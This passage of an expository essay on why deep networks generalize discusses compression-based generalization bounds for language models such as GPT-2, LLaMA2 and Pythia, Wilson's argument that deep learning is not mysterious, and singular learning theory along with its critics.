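$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 1,000-byte file gives a gap of at most 0.24. The formula holds for any training and compression methods, as long as the decoder does not depend on the data.

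This kind of bound passes the random-label test. A file that reproduces $n$ random labels from ten classes needs at least $n\log_2 10$ bits on average, because random labels can't be compressed further. The bound on the gap is then at least $\sqrt{\ln(10)/2}$, or about 1.07, for any $n$. A network trained on true labels may fit in a much smaller file, so the bound can distinguish learning from memorisation.

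### Certificates for language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The usual loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, cap it by mixing the model's probabilities with a small amount of uniform guessing. They treat whole documents as the independent examples.

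There are far fewer documents than weights, so the model has to fit in a very small file. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, but restricted the changes from its random starting weights to a small random family of low-rank changes. The file then only has to store the coordinates of the change. The resulting bound is 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. This corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 1 in 4,500 instead of 1 in 50,000.

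The compressed model often produces ungrammatical text, and its measured loss on held-out documents is 10.53 bits. The ordinary GPT-2 has a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound is 70.76 bits. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only for the compressed model, which performs too poorly for practical use.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) fixed much of this by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a text depend on one another, but the differences between each token's loss and its expected value given the preceding text still average out. With trillions of tokens, rounding each weight of a finished model to a few bits is enough compression. The table compares the paper's bounds with the earlier one.

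| Certified model | Unit of data | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained in compressed form | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, rounded weights | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large, rounded weights | Token | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2-bit weights | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2-bit weights | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These bounds apply to usable models, and they reflect more than simple word statistics, since the best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts from the last few tokens alone, was 10.5 bits. But the guarantee is narrower than the document bound's. It holds the contexts in the dataset fixed and limits the average loss when we redraw the next token after each one, so it does not cover a new prompt.

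The bounds also get worse as models get larger. At exactly two bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the file size adds about 6 percentage points to the error-rate bound for the 7-billion-weight model and about 20 points for the 70-billion-weight model. The reported bounds on the rate of wrong top predictions are 47.5% and 58.3%, respectively. These figures imply that the larger model makes fewer errors on the dataset, but its larger file gives it a worse bound.

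Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tighten the token bound for models with one weight for every 20 training tokens, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Let $c$ be the file size per training token, measured in natural-logarithm units (nats, each about 1.44 bits), let $v$ be the vocabulary size and let Σ measure how much the loss varies around the model's own expectation. The gap between the compressed model's expected loss and the original model's training loss is at most

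$$c\ln v+\Sigma\sqrt c+\sqrt{2c}+\text{loss from rounding}.$$

The largest term is now proportional to $c$ instead of $\sqrt c$. With three bits per weight, $c$ is about 1/9, and a vocabulary of 50,000 makes this term 1.2. The earlier method would give at least 2.6. Finzi and colleagues put the total at about 1.8 nats per token, which is added to a training loss of about 2. Uniform guessing has a loss of about 11.

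They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a public family of models with up to 12 billion weights, after rounding each weight to four bits. The bound improved with model size, but only because the two small terms shrank; $c\ln v$ and $\sqrt{2c}$ stay the same at a fixed number of bits per weight. Rounding did not work properly on the largest model, so they left it out.

Finzi and colleagues argued that $c$ itself falls by estimating how much information training transfers into the weights, using the area between the loss curve and the final loss. This amount grew roughly like the square root of model size, so the amount per token falls as models grow. The estimate is not a strict bound, and *Requential Coding* (2026) replaced it with an actual code. With training data fixed at 2 billion tokens, its bounds and the true test loss both improve as models grow, and the bounds are tighter than those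 from an idealised version of 4-bit rounding. The bounds still apply to student models trained to imitate the original, rather than to the original itself.

### Whether compressibility removes the mystery

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that bounds like these had already explained the random-label experiments, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". A model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still prefer simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. When the data lie on a line, the fitted polynomial is nearly a line, but the same model can also fit pure noise exactly. Unlike classical bounds, which penalise the model for everything it could fit, a compression bound depends only on the fit it produced.

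He cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights, where guessing gives 90%. He also argues that larger networks end up more compressible, which would explain why extra weights help. The evidence for this is mixed. The document bounds for compressed GPT-2 models with 124 to 849 million weights ranged only from 11.95 to 12.12 bits, and the bounds from simple rounding got worse with size. *Requential Coding* supports him better by showing that better compression methods exist for large models, but it doesn't explain why training makes those models compressible.

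The main objection to treating a certificate as an explanation is that it replaces the question of why the network predicts well with the question of why training finds a network that both fits the data and compresses. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which extends compression bounds to language models trained on automatically checked answers, notes that PAC-Bayes places no constraint on how we select the model. If gradient descent had returned a network that memorised its data, the theorem would still be true, but the bound would be vacuous. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not explain why the complexity is low.

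Wilson's partial answer is that simple solutions tend to be flat, meaning that many nearby weight settings work almost as well, so they fill more of the weight space. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. If that holds generally, almost any method of finding a low-loss network would find one that predicts well. Why larger models are more strongly biased toward compressible solutions is, he says, an open question. He counts feature learning among the things that do set neural networks apart.

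Wilson is right about what the random-label experiments refute, but he leaves open most of what people wanted to know about deep learning.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes the idea of volume precise. Choose a prior over the weights and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the probability that random weights have an expected loss within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

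$$V(\varepsilon)\approx \text{constant}\times\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\ln 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

for a number λ, the learning coefficient, and a whole number $m$. The negative logarithm of $V(\varepsilon)$ resembles a pointwise dimension, except that the ball contains weights with nearly the same loss instead of nearly the same function.

In an ordinary model with $p$ weights, the loss near its minimum is shaped like a bowl. The low-loss region is an ellipsoid with a radius proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in every direction, so the coefficient $\lambda$ is $p/2$. Networks have flat directions and places where those directions cross, which make $\lambda$ smaller. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the low-loss region covers 0.008% of the square if the loss is $a^2+b^2$, which has $\lambda=1$, and 5.6% if the loss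 is $a^2b^2$, which has $\lambda=1/2$.

λ matters because it takes the place of half the parameter count in the formula for Bayesian prediction error. If we draw a network from the posterior distribution after $n$ examples, its expected loss is approximately

$$L_0+\frac{\lambda+\nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the lowest loss near the solution and ν is a second quantity that measures fluctuations. A network with a million weights could therefore learn as quickly as a much smaller model. The formula holds in the limit of large $n$ and for Bayesian sampling, not for SGD.

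The limit can be very far away. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers a network with 128 tanh neurons, 256 weights and no biases that learns the function $f(x)=0$. An ordinary model with 256 weights would have λ = 128. In this network, setting the 128 output weights to zero gives the right function whatever the other 128 weights are, and λ is 64.

But no realistic dataset would reveal that value. The post expands the network's output in a series of polynomials whose contributions to the loss shrink very quickly. With $n$ examples, contributions well below $1/n$ cannot be detected, and the number of detectable ones grows only like $(\ln n)^2$. The effective coefficient at a realistic $n$ is therefore far below 64. A sampling experiment agreed with this growth rate, though the post cautions that such measurements are delicate. The post still supports measuring low-loss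 volume at a finite precision, but it rejects the claim that singularities, the points where flat directions cross, determine that volume in real networks.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* raises a different objection, about which functions have large volumes. It points out that λ counts redundancy in how a model represents a function. We could design a model with many ways to express a complicated polynomial and few ways to express a constant. Bayesian learning would then favour the polynomial, and the theory would still apply. A low λ therefore implies good predictions only if the functions that the architecture represents redundantly also suit real data.

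In the discussion below the post, the mathematician Daniel Murfet said he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how an overparameterised model can predict well at all, but does not explain why neural networks do so on natural data. That would require facts about networks and data that the general theorems leave out. The author agreed that this was the criticism. Murfet still sees value in reducing the problem to explaining why $L_0$, λ and ν are small.

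The author's own explanation is that simple functions occupy far more of a network's weight space than complicated ones, and that SGD roughly samples at random from the weights that fit the data. This is close to Wilson's argument. One commenter objected that the difference between SGD and random sampling matters more than people realise, because networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the examples even though they can learn the general rule.
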